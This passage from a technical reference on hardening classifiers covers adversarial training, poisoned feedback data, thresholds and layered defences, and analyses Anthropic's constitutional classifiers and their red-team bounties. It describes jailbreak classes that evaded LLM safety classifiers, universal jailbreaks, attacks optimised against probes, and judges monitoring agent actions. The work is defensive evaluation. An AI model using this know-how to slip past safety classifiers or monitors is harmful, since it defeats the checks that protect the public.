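4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has run ten times.
5. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and adjust the model's parameters slightly to reduce it.

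The attack on the next batch uses the adjusted model, so it can target the weaknesses that remain, which a fixed collection of altered images can't do.

Each of the ten attack rounds takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so the whole step should take about 11 times as much. Asante and colleagues measured a smaller difference. On a single GPU, ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 3.3 minutes and adversarial training took 18.7 minutes, or 5.8 times as long. On Tiny-ImageNet-200, which has 200 classes, the times were 65 and 230 minutes, or 3.6 times as long. Raff and colleagues' estimate of 100 to more than 1,000 times is far higher, so a company should measure the training time on its own model before ruling the method out.

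### Which alterations to train on

The set of changes a simulated attacker is allowed to make determines what the model learns to resist, and making that set too wide can do harm. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) studied this with a spam filter in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*. They turned each message into a list of 128 numbers and let a simulated spammer change them, as long as the new list's cosine similarity to the original stayed high enough. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

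One example shows why the limit matters. Rewording a fake account warning left its similarity at 0.992, while replacing it with random letters reduced the similarity to 0.735. The random letters were better at fooling the filter, so an attacker without a limit would choose them. But no real spammer could use such messages, so training a filter on them prepares it for attacks it will never face.

Benfield and colleagues then tested filters on email from later years. They compared minimum similarities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, with 100 random starting points for each. The loosest limit, 0.9, consistently gave the worst median performance. They also varied how many messages the simulated spammer controlled. Letting it control ten gave the best filter for 2001 and 2006 but a worse one for 2002 and 2003, so no single setting was best for every year. The main comparison with other methods uses the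 best setting for each test year, which a filter maker couldn't know in advance. The simulated spammer also changes numbers instead of words, so even a permitted change may not correspond to any message a person could write.

For invoices, a rule based on meaning is probably better than a similarity score: an altered fraudulent invoice must still pay the fraudster.

### The cost in clean accuracy

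Papers on hardened models usually report clean accuracy without stating what an ordinary model would have achieved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 adversarially trained image classifiers published from 2018 to 2024. The last column of the table covers the 90 classifiers for which the accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture was known.

| Images and permitted change | Hardened models | Average clean accuracy | Average accuracy under attack | Average loss of clean accuracy, same architecture |
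|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value by up to 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length up to 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, each value by up to 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, each value by up to 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

Compared with the best ordinary model of any architecture, the average loss ranged from 7.7 to 29.5 points. This comparison matters to a company that could otherwise use the best model available, but it mixes the effect of adversarial training with differences in architecture. The loss was smaller for the strongest CIFAR-10 model, which had 93.6% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, and 75.3% accuracy under attack.

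Suppose again that 1% of inputs are attacks and that hardening reduces their success rate from 33% to 10%. If hardening also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by eight points, it is worthwhile only if a successful attack does at least 34 times as much harm as an ordinary error, even before counting the extra computing.

Hardening a finished model can reduce its accuracy on clean inputs just as much. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) shows this trade-off in a search task, where models find the stored photograph taken at the same place as a new one. After three passes through the data, plain adversarial training had reduced the share of correct first results by 9.5 points on one model and 6.9 on another, while a variant designed for the task had reduced it by 2.2 and 1.4 points. A company willing to lose at most five points could not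 use any version from plain adversarial training, but it could use the variant, which reached 47.3% and 55.3% correct under attack. Plain adversarial training eventually exceeded those scores, but only after losing 14.3 and 13.0 points of clean performance.

Newer methods also reduce how much clean accuracy classifiers lose when they are trained to resist attacks. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, trained one network on CIFAR-10 with several methods under the same conditions. Standard adversarial training gave 85.1% clean accuracy and 51.6% under AutoAttack, a widely used set of four strong attacks. Their own method gave 88.2% and 55.4%. It trains the network to output a measure of the evidence for each class, and penalises changes in that measure when an image is altered.

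They also found that several hardened models were harder to fool, but their uncertainty was a worse guide to when they might be wrong, which accuracy figures don't reveal. At the invoice company, where the clerk checks only the invoices that the classifier is unsure about, more of the frauds that fool the classifier would bypass the clerk. With errors held to 5%, three leading methods could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked images and would have had to refer the rest to someone else. So when the company retrains its classifier, it should also measure how many of the remaining errors reach the clerk.

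### Attacking only part of each batch

Most of the extra computing in adversarial training goes into generating attacks, which suggests attacking only some of the images. The question is which ones. Earlier methods choose images that the model finds difficult, for example those with a high loss or a narrow margin between the correct class and the runner-up. Asante and colleagues object that the model may classify an image confidently and still change its answer after a small alteration. Their method, published in October 2026, tests for this directly:

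1. Make a changed copy x̃ of each image x in the batch, for example by flipping it, shifting it or erasing a patch.
2. Compute s = ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖ / (‖x − x̃‖ + η). Here f gives the model's raw class scores, the double bars measure length, and η is a small number that prevents division by zero.
3. Attack the 20% of images with the highest s, and leave the other 80% unaltered.
4. Adjust the model using the loss on both groups.

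The table compares the methods when each attacks 20% of a batch. "Under attack" means accuracy against a 50-step version of the attack used in training.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 under attack | Minutes | Tiny-ImageNet clean | Tiny-ImageNet under attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.5% | 0.0% | 3 | 44.5% | 0.0% | 65 |
| Attack every image | 73.9% | 36.1% | 19 | 37.2% | 8.8% | 230 |
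| Attack a random 20% | 71.4% | 32.0% | not reported | 29.0% | 8.8% | not reported |
| Attack by high loss | 44.7% | 29.5% | 24 | 26.3% | 7.7% | 248 |
| Attack by narrow margin | 73.6% | 31.9% | 100 | 31.2% | 5.9% | 403 |
| New method | 74.4% | 38.5% | 16 | 38.7% | 12.9% | 114 |

On these figures, the new method takes less time than attacking every image and is more accurate, with or without an attack. On MNIST's handwritten digits, it was about as robust as attacking every image (93.5% against 93.9%). The two older selection rules were slower than attacking every image, and under attack they did no better than choosing images at random.

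The advantage may not hold elsewhere. The ordinary network had only 83.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it had probably had little training, since Bunzel lists 93.0% for a similar one. Full adversarial training reached 36.1% under attack here, but Sournac and colleagues got 51.6% with a larger network and against a stronger attack. The new method may therefore have outperformed a weak version of full adversarial training, its main alternative. Asante and colleagues also tested only with PGD, the kind of attack they had trained on, so their results don't rule out hidden gradients like those Athalye and colleagues found.

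The time savings are uncertain too. Compared with full adversarial training, which attacks every image, the new method saved 56% of the training time on CIFAR-100 but only 14% on CIFAR-10. The two datasets have the same number of training images, and the new method took about 16 minutes on each. Full adversarial training took 19 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 37 on CIFAR-100, so those two runs may not have included the same amount of training. The 14% saving is probably the fairer estimate for small images. It is modest because the new method also has to make and score a changed copy of every image.

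The idea is still useful for condition A. The company could check which invoices the text-recognition software reads differently after a slight change in brightness, and make most of its altered examples from those.

### When a repair fits only the known attack

A model trained on one kind of alteration may learn to handle only that alteration. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* by laying semi-transparent geometric shapes over photographs. They trained three copies of ResNet50, an image classifier, further on ImageNet, with shapes over half of the images. The shapes formed a single pattern in one colour scheme for the first copy, the same pattern in two colour schemes for the second, and random patterns in those two colour schemes for the third.

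The retrained models coped with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not with new colours. People had little trouble with such images. Six participants averaged above 93% at every level of opacity for the one pattern they saw.

For condition A, this suggests that darkening and blurring invoices may not prepare the software for a photograph taken under a yellow lamp. The company should vary the colour of the light as well as its strength, and reserve one kind of bad light for testing.

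The same difficulty arises with language models. Sharma and colleagues tried to train harmful behaviour out of a model using successful attacks as training examples. In preliminary experiments, the improvement did not reliably carry over from one setting to another, such as from ordinary text to computer code. This was one of their reasons for building separate classifiers.

### What more data buys

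A developer who can't predict the next attack might hope that a much larger and more varied training set would cover it. The main experiment by Zimmerli and colleagues gives an idea of how far this helps. They tested 36 existing image models, trained on anything from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, on the standard ImageNet task of choosing among 1,000 classes. Their alterations fell into six groups:

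- random changes in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- two kinds of geometric overlay
- added objects
- common faults such as noise and blur
- artistic versions of the same subjects.

None of the attacks used knowledge of the model. Averaged over the six groups, the attack success rate in per cent followed

attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images).

Each tenfold increase in data therefore went with a fall of about 3.2 percentage points. The formula gives 36% for 1.2 million images and 23% for 22 billion. To halve the 36%, a developer would need more than 500,000 times as many images.

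Even this may be too optimistic, because the models with more data also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, they obtained

attack success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(number of images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(number of parameters).

For models of the same size, ten times as much data added less than half a point, while ten times as many parameters added 12.5 points. These separate estimates are imprecise because few large models have small training sets and few small models have large ones. The researchers point out that developers can seldom increase one without the other, so the simpler formula is still useful. A larger model also costs more every time it runs, whereas extra data costs more only during training.

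The choice of images seemed to matter more than their number. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million selected images. A model of almost the same size, trained on 155 times as many images from the web, was nearly as robust. Many models trained on loosely filtered web images did worse than the amount of data would predict. The training method mattered less. Average attack success was 34.3% for models trained on labelled images, 28.4% for those that learned from images alone, and 27.9% for those that learned by matching images with text. The groups also differed in model size and data, which may explain some of these differences.

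The study compared finished models, and DINOv2-G differs from the other models in architecture and training as well as in how its developers selected the images, so we can't attribute its whole advantage to curation. Zimmerli and colleagues also note that the training sets were poorly documented and that gradient-based attacks might follow a different trend.

Their formulas describe the effect of adding more data of every kind, not of adding data for one known weakness, which may help much more. If the classifier has seen 30 invoices in a language, another 300 could make a large difference, whereas 300 more in a common language would probably make none.

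### Data from written rules

For some harms there are hardly any natural examples to collect. A developer who wants a classifier to block requests for help with chemical weapons can't wait for thousands of real ones. Sharma and colleagues therefore generated most of the training data for Anthropic's safety classifiers from written rules. They trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers, in these stages:

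1. Write the rules. One list names harmful topics, and another names harmless ones, such as school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking.
2. Generate examples. A language model without safety training writes requests for every topic, and both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals.
3. Vary the examples. Software translates and paraphrases them, changes the surrounding instructions, and applies known jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination.
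4. Attack automatically. A language model receives descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new ones, including attacks spread over a long conversation.
5. Add ordinary text. Large pools of harmless requests and answers teach the classifiers what normal use looks like.

When a new threat appears, the developers can add a rule and generate new data from it, which is much faster than collecting and labelling examples by hand. The rules also show outsiders what the classifier is supposed to block. But the data can cover only the topics and techniques that somebody has described, so a topic missing from the rules may have no examples.

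When Sharma and colleagues trained on every attack from stage 4's automated red teaming that had produced harmful text, the classifiers began to block too many harmless requests. Many of those attacks hadn't obtained an answer to the original question, so training on them led the classifiers to treat loosely related text as harmful. The researchers then kept only attacks whose answers resembled those an unrestricted model would give, and added about as many harmless questions on the same topics. These attacks and questions together made up less than 2% of the training examples.

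The bounty tested a prototype whose training data included automated attacks. The published automated results come from a later system, designed only to block help with chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues left the automated attacks out of that system's training data. They had found that the harmless examples from stage 4 were too close to the harmful topics and made the labels unreliable. The results below therefore can't show how well automated red teaming works as a source of training data.

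| Measure | Language model alone | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused, from 5,681 attempts with techniques kept out of training | 14% | over 95% |
| Additional refusals in 5,000 ordinary conversations | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Additional computing cost | – | 23.7% |

The improvement against attacks is large, but the test was probably easier than it looks. The held-out attacks were new to the classifier that screens requests, but the classifier that screens answers may have been trained on similar examples, because different attacks can produce similar answers. The answer classifier did better on the held-out attacks than on the others. Sharma and colleagues suggest that some held-out attacks lowered the quality of the model's answers, which made those answers look more suspicious. All the attempts also concerned the same ten questions.

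The rate of additional refusals is low partly because the subject is narrow, and most people never ask about anything close to chemical weapons. The increase of 0.38 percentage points amounts to 19 of 5,000 conversations. When the researchers used the improved method with the bounty's broader rules, the false positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%.

### Harmless look-alikes

An example from the invoice map shows why harmless data matter as much as attacks. If the company adds 1,000 dark photographs of fraudulent invoices to the training data and none of genuine ones, the easiest rule for the classifier to learn is that dark photographs are fraudulent. It would then catch the frauds in condition A, but also reject honest suppliers who photograph their invoices in a badly lit warehouse. Adding dark photographs of genuine invoices makes that rule useless, so the classifier has to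 learn from something other than darkness.

The wording of a harmless request can also mislead a classifier. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?" A classifier that reacts to the word "bomb" would block it. The paper's own classifier wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless requests in a test made up of such cases.

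Training on harmless examples also helps a classifier stop attacks. Developers usually set a limit on false positives and then choose the strictest threshold that stays within it. If the classifier gives high scores to harmless text that resembles an attack, they have to raise the threshold, which lets some attacks through. Training the classifier to give such text low scores allows them to lower the threshold. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, adding data generated from the harmless rules improved attack detection by more than 40%, even though the classifiers without these data had still trained on the pools of ordinary text.

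The harmless rules covered three kinds of content: harmless chemistry, harmless subjects outside chemistry, and harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as planning a robbery. The last kind counts as harmless because the classifier's only task is to recognise help with chemical weapons. Performance fell when the researchers removed any one of the three. In preliminary experiments, they also looked for topics that a version of the classifier blocked too often, added them to the harmless rules, and retrained the classifier, which reduced false positives.

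The remaining errors fell mostly on people with a legitimate interest in chemistry. On 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, the language model alone refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set for specialists. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors at the same level of robustness. The average of 0.38 points is a poor guide to how often the system would wrongly block a chemist, so a failure map should have rows for false positives as well as missed attacks.

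Newer pipelines produce look-alikes systematically. In *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a language model writes pairs of examples, one risky and one harmless, that share superficial features, so the classifier can't separate them by those features alone. *BARRED* (2026) starts from a written policy and generates cases close to the boundary between permitted and forbidden. Because such cases are easy to mislabel, several language models debate each label before the example enters the training set. On four tasks, small models trained on these data matched or outperformed much larger ones. Removing the debate made the data worse. This is consistent with Anthropic's experience, where harmless examples too close to the harmful topics made the training data less reliable.

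### Feedback that an attacker can influence

Once a classifier is in use, its decisions provide new training data with almost no extra work. But some of those data come from attackers, and the labels may be wrong even if nobody tampers with them. In the invented invoice map, fraudsters send about 500 poor photographs a year, and the company accepts 20% of them. If nobody discovers these 100 frauds and the company labels every paid invoice as genuine, the next version of the classifier will train on them as genuine invoices, and the most misleading examples will come from poor photographs, the condition that most needs repair.

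A fraudster can also do this deliberately, for example by submitting many small, honest invoices with an unusual layout, waiting until the company has retrained the classifier, and then using the same layout for a fraud. Poisoning can also cause wrongful rejections, as when spammers taught a filter to block legitimate mail. Complaints about wrongly rejected invoices are especially risky as training data, because fraudsters have a strong incentive to complain.

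Sharma and colleagues collected their pool of harmless text from outside contractors rather than from live conversations. This means an attacker can't add text to the pool just by using the chatbot. But contractors may write differently from real users, so the training data may represent ordinary requests less well. The researchers used live conversations to measure how often the finished system refused, and a company can do the same with its own traffic. Misleading examples in a test can distort the measurement, but they don't directly change the model.

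The invoice company probably can't avoid live data, because it needs recent invoices from real suppliers. It can wait to label an invoice genuine until the supplier has confirmed the payment through a separate channel. It can also limit how many invoices each account contributes. With a limit of five, 200 uploads from one account would add at most five examples, although a patient fraudster could open more accounts. Before using each new version, the company should run it and the old version on a fixed set of invoices with verified labels, including some from every row of the failure map. If the new version misses more fraud in any row, the company can keep the old one while it examines the data added since the last training.

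## Thresholds and layers of defence

Retraining changes the scores that a classifier gives, but developers still have to choose the score at which it blocks an input. Suppose that the score is a reliable probability q, so that 20% of the inputs with a score of 0.2 really are harmful. Let c_m be the cost of missing a harmful input and c_f the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is cheaper on average when

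q·c_m > (1 − q)·c_f,  which means  q > c_f / (c_f + c_m).

If paying a fraudulent invoice costs a company 99 times as much as rejecting an honest one, the company should reject every invoice with more than a 1% chance of being fraudulent. An invoice with a 5% chance of being fraudulent is probably honest, but rejecting 100 such invoices costs less than paying the five or so that are fraudulent.

Few classifiers give such reliable scores, and few companies know both costs, so developers usually start from a false positive rate they can accept. The resulting threshold depends on which harmless inputs they use to measure that rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set two safety systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's real traffic, one system refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.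 In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) also found that a threshold set to block 1% of one collection of harmless prompts blocked a different share of another. A company should therefore set the threshold on its own recent traffic, then remeasure the miss rate for every row of the failure map.

### The safety margin

In this example, invoices that score between 1% and 50% fall in the safety margin, a band of probably harmless inputs that the company chooses to block. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why Anthropic gives its cybersecurity classifiers such a margin. Many jailbreaks are narrow and get only a few additional kinds of request past the classifier. If the classifier normally blocks many harmless requests too, the requests that a narrow jailbreak gets through may well be harmless.

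In a later post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Its classifiers are meant to block the two most dangerous categories. They also block a large share of the third, which includes tasks such as listing the services on a publicly accessible network. These blocked requests make up much of the margin.

A margin is less useful against an attacker who can push the score far into the harmless range. Anthropic accepts that a universal jailbreak would let a whole class of harmful requests through, whatever the margin.

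The margin makes the classifier flag some harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that Claude Fable 5, which had a wider margin than earlier models, handed the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model. Developers can reduce these false alarms by improving the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote its rules to list harmless uses in detail, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful requests but published no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the narrower margin lets more attacks through.

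### How many flags are correct

When harmful inputs are rare, even a very low false positive rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that a chat service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, and that its classifier flags 5,000 (the figures are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless exchanges | 4,910 | 9,994,990 | 9,999,900 |

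The classifier catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags only about one harmless exchange in 2,000. Yet only 90 of the 5,000 flags, or 1.8%, are correct. If π is the share of inputs that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

If the miss and false positive rates stayed the same but there were 10,000 harmful exchanges a day, about 65% of the flags would be correct. If there were only 100, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000 for half of the flags to be correct.

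This problem can go unnoticed in a test set. In the invented mail test at the start of this reference, 10% of messages were harmful and 91% of the filter's flags were correct. On traffic in which one message in 100,000 is harmful, a much larger share of the same filter's flags would be wrong.

The response to a flag should therefore depend on how likely the flag is to be wrong. Withholding one answer does an innocent user little harm. If each flag came from a different user, closing accounts after a single flag would punish about 55 innocent users for every guilty one.

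### Two ways to combine layers

A developer can add a second classifier to catch more attacks or to reduce false alarms, but one arrangement seldom achieves both.

Suppose first that any layer may block an input, so that an attack has to get past all of them. If the layers err independently, their miss rates multiply, and layers that miss 10% and 20% of attacks together miss 2%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) remarks that everyone recommends layers but nobody states what a layer is worth. The multiplication gives an answer, but usually too favourable a one, because an attack that gets past one layer often has a better than average chance against the next. If p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the exact result, as Alotaibi and Ahmed set out, is

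share of attacks that pass both layers = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

For miss rates of 10% and 20%, the square root is 0.12. With a correlation of 0.5, the layers together miss 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 8% of attacks. The weaker layer therefore reduces the miss rate from 10% to 8%, a quarter of the reduction that independence would give. The correlation can't exceed about 0.67, because the attacks that pass both layers can't outnumber those that pass the stronger one. At that limit, the weaker layer stops none of the attacks that the stronger one misses.

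Harmless inputs also have to get past every layer, so each layer can add false positives. If two layers wrongly block 1% and 2% of harmless inputs, together they block between 2% and 3%, depending on how much their errors overlap.

The alternative is a cascade, in which a first stage that uses little compute examines every input and sends only suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more. An attack succeeds if either stage misses it. If the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 10% of those it receives, the cascade misses 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 11.8%. Gmail's file router created the same kind of risk, since a specialised scanner can't catch a file that never reaches it. A cascade does have few false positives, though. If the first stage sends 10% of harmless inputs to the second, which wrongly blocks 0.5% of those, the overall false positive rate is 0.05%.

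| | Any layer may block | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| An attack succeeds if | every layer misses it | either stage misses it |
| The system blocks a harmless input if | any layer flags it | both stages flag it |
| If the layers tend to miss the same attacks | the total miss rate rises | the total miss rate falls |

If any single layer can block an input, developers should look for layers that fail on different inputs. In a cascade, the first stage needs a very low miss rate because later stages cannot correct its misses.

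### Choosing layers that fail differently

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that stacking safety techniques works only if they fail in different ways. It is hard to judge from descriptions of the techniques whether they do. Brink, van Stijn and colleagues write in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems* that an attacker facing a vote among several models has to account for all of them. They reviewed published defences but did not test them. The attacker may need little extra effort if the same change to an input fools every model.

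Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often layers fail together. The layers checked what an AI agent (a language model that can use tools) was about to do, such as deleting a database. One layer was a set of 174 rules that looked for patterns in the action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. Of 1,119 test actions, 560 were harmful enough that a layer should have blocked them.

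| Pair of layers | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The two judges' result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Replacing one of them with the rules cut the joint miss rate to a quarter, even though the rules missed more actions on their own.

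A layer's accuracy alone was a poor guide to its value. In Yang's tests, adding rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But the added rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Yet a crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of harmful actions by itself, caught a few of the judges' misses. To compare candidate layers, a developer can run each one on the attacks that the present system misses and count how many it catches.

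The rules and judges may not remain nearly independent in use. The rules' developers had used 473 of the 560 harmful actions, or others from the same collections, to tune or extend the rules. The rules missed 52.9% of the remaining 87, which came from a different source. On another outside collection, where every layer missed most of the harmful actions, the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Nobody attacked the system during the test, and someone who knows the rules can write a harmful action that matches none of them. Yang also could not establish how much of the judges' shared failure was due to their similarity and how much was due to some actions being hard for any judge. Estimates of the share due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%.

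Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards against attackers who adapt. They ran an automated attack on Vicuna-7B, an older open language model, with each of seven safeguards in place separately. The attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard. A guard model, which classifies requests and answers, reduced this to 3%. A safeguard that queries the model with several altered copies of each prompt reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. The guard model therefore provided nearly all the protection, but it was less effective against a second kind of attack, which got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort.

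Among the six weaker safeguards, misses had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. This doesn't show that the safeguards share weaknesses, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others even without a safeguard. Two separate runs of the attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. The correlations between safeguards also don't belong in the formula for joint misses, because the formula requires both layers to receive the same inputs and each safeguard faced prompts optimised against it.

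Testing the assembled system avoids this problem. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested theirs, it let through more attacks than expected from the separate tests, in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. It also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with an expected 60%. Some safeguards alter the prompt or the model's instructions, which can change how later layers respond.

For the invoice company, a second classifier trained on the same invoices would probably repeat many of the first one's errors. A rule that holds any payment to a new bank account until the supplier confirms it by telephone uses different information. The rule could still fail together with the classifier if both relied on a misread account number, so it should check the number the bank will use for the payment.

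### A redesign around two known failures

Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic published in January 2026, replaces Sharma and colleagues' separate classifiers for requests and answers. Testers had found two classes of attack that got past them. One hid a harmful request among harmless material. The other disguised the answer so that it looked harmless when classified without the request.

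Both classes of attack tend to make the model's answers worse. In tests of two such attacks, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues were little reassured by these drops, because the difference between them suggested that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

Their first change was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the request. It checks the request, then checks the exchange repeatedly as the model writes, so it can stop an answer partway through. A disguised answer now has to get past a classifier that also has the request explaining the disguise. This classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair because it used a larger model to check the answers.

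To reduce the cost, they built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The smaller one costs about a third as much per exchange as the larger one and passes on about 10% of the traffic. If the larger one costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units,

of which the first stage accounts for 0.33, or 77%. Although it is the cheap stage, it runs on everything. Halving the share of traffic that it passes on would save only 12% of the total, whereas halving its own cost would save 38%. The cascade and other improvements together cut the exchange classifier's cost by a factor of 5.4, but an updated second-stage model alone would have cut it by a factor of 3.

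The next step was to cut the first stage's added computation to almost nothing by using a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the text is. The protected model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds only this last calculation. For one open model, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 elementary operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

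The label "harmful" applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often starts with harmless text. A probe trained to flag every token in such an exchange would learn to flag harmless openings. The researchers therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored highest. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger a flag.

The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all of them had learned from much the same data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more of the recorded jailbreaks than combining two classifiers. The researchers chose the weights on the same jailbreaks they used to test the combinations, which favours all the combinations somewhat, but the probe and classifier did almost as well with equal weights.

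In the final system, the probe monitors everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

A high score from either the probe or the classifier can therefore outweigh a slightly low score from the other. But the system is a cascade, so an attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the classifier. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a simpler probe on one layer of Vicuna-7B caught 89% of plain harmful requests but none of those optimised by an attack that could check each candidate prompt against the probe. The people who tested Anthropic's system had only ordinary access to the protected model, so their results don't establish how well its probe would work against an attacker who could read its scores.

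### What the red-team counts support

Anthropic tested four designs with paid red teams. An attack counted as a high-risk finding if it obtained answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The intervals in the table were added for this report and assume a Poisson model, in which findings occur independently and at a constant rate per query.

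| Design | High-risk findings | Queries | Findings per 100,000 queries (95% interval) | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 (1.0–3.2) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 (0.1–3.2) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 (0.3–2.1) | 28 | 0.036% |
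| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 (0.01–2.8) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues rank the final design as the most robust, but all four intervals overlap. If the exchange classifier were no better than the old pair, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to it about 25% of the time. The same figure for the final design is about 15%. The three newer designs together had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce an advantage this large over the old pair only about 4% of the time. The counts are therefore moderate evidence that the newer designs as a group are more robust than the old pair, but almost no evidence for any ranking among them.

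The designs also protected different models, and before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading rubrics and raised the top reward. These changes probably made the later tests harder to withstand, so they don't explain the lower rates. Still, the number of queries is an imperfect measure of effort because one person can send thousands of similar ones.

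The low rate of findings in the bounty reflects what its participants could do, and more capable attackers could do more. The cascade had the same rate as the single exchange classifier, and no participant found a jailbreak that drew answers to all eight questions nearly as detailed as an unprotected model's. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

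Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final design and found no jailbreak that drew answers to all eight questions with even half the detail. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the design on live traffic without acting on its decisions, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The paper compares this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported, but the paper's own rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the new architecture. The cascade of two exchange classifiers refused even less. The final design's clearest advantage is that it uses about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute.

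The classifier may no longer be as robust as it was. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reported in May that a newer attack got most of a set of harmful biology prompts past the classifiers Anthropic had deployed by then.

### Referring uncertain cases

A classifier can also abstain, leaving the decision to a person or another system. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes such a system as a classifier h with a confidence score g and a threshold τ. The system returns h(x) if g(x) ≥ τ and abstains otherwise. Its coverage is the share of inputs it decides itself.

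How much abstention helps depends on whether the classifier's errors have the lowest confidence scores. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of invoices. If all its errors had the lowest scores, it could refer that 10% and make no errors on the rest. If it referred only 5%, its accuracy on the remainder could be at most 0.90/0.95 = 94.7%. Real classifiers do worse because they give some of their errors high confidence scores.

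Rabanser and Papernot show that a common remedy, recalibrating the scores to match actual error rates, usually does little for abstention. If a correction halves every score, the order stays the same, so the least certain 5% are still the same invoices. Improving abstention requires a better ranking, for example from combining several models or using more information about each input.

An attack can damage how a classifier ranks its answers by confidence, as well as the answers themselves, so even a hardened classifier may be confident when it is wrong. In tests by Sournac and colleagues, attacks harmed abstention more than common faults such as noise and blur did.

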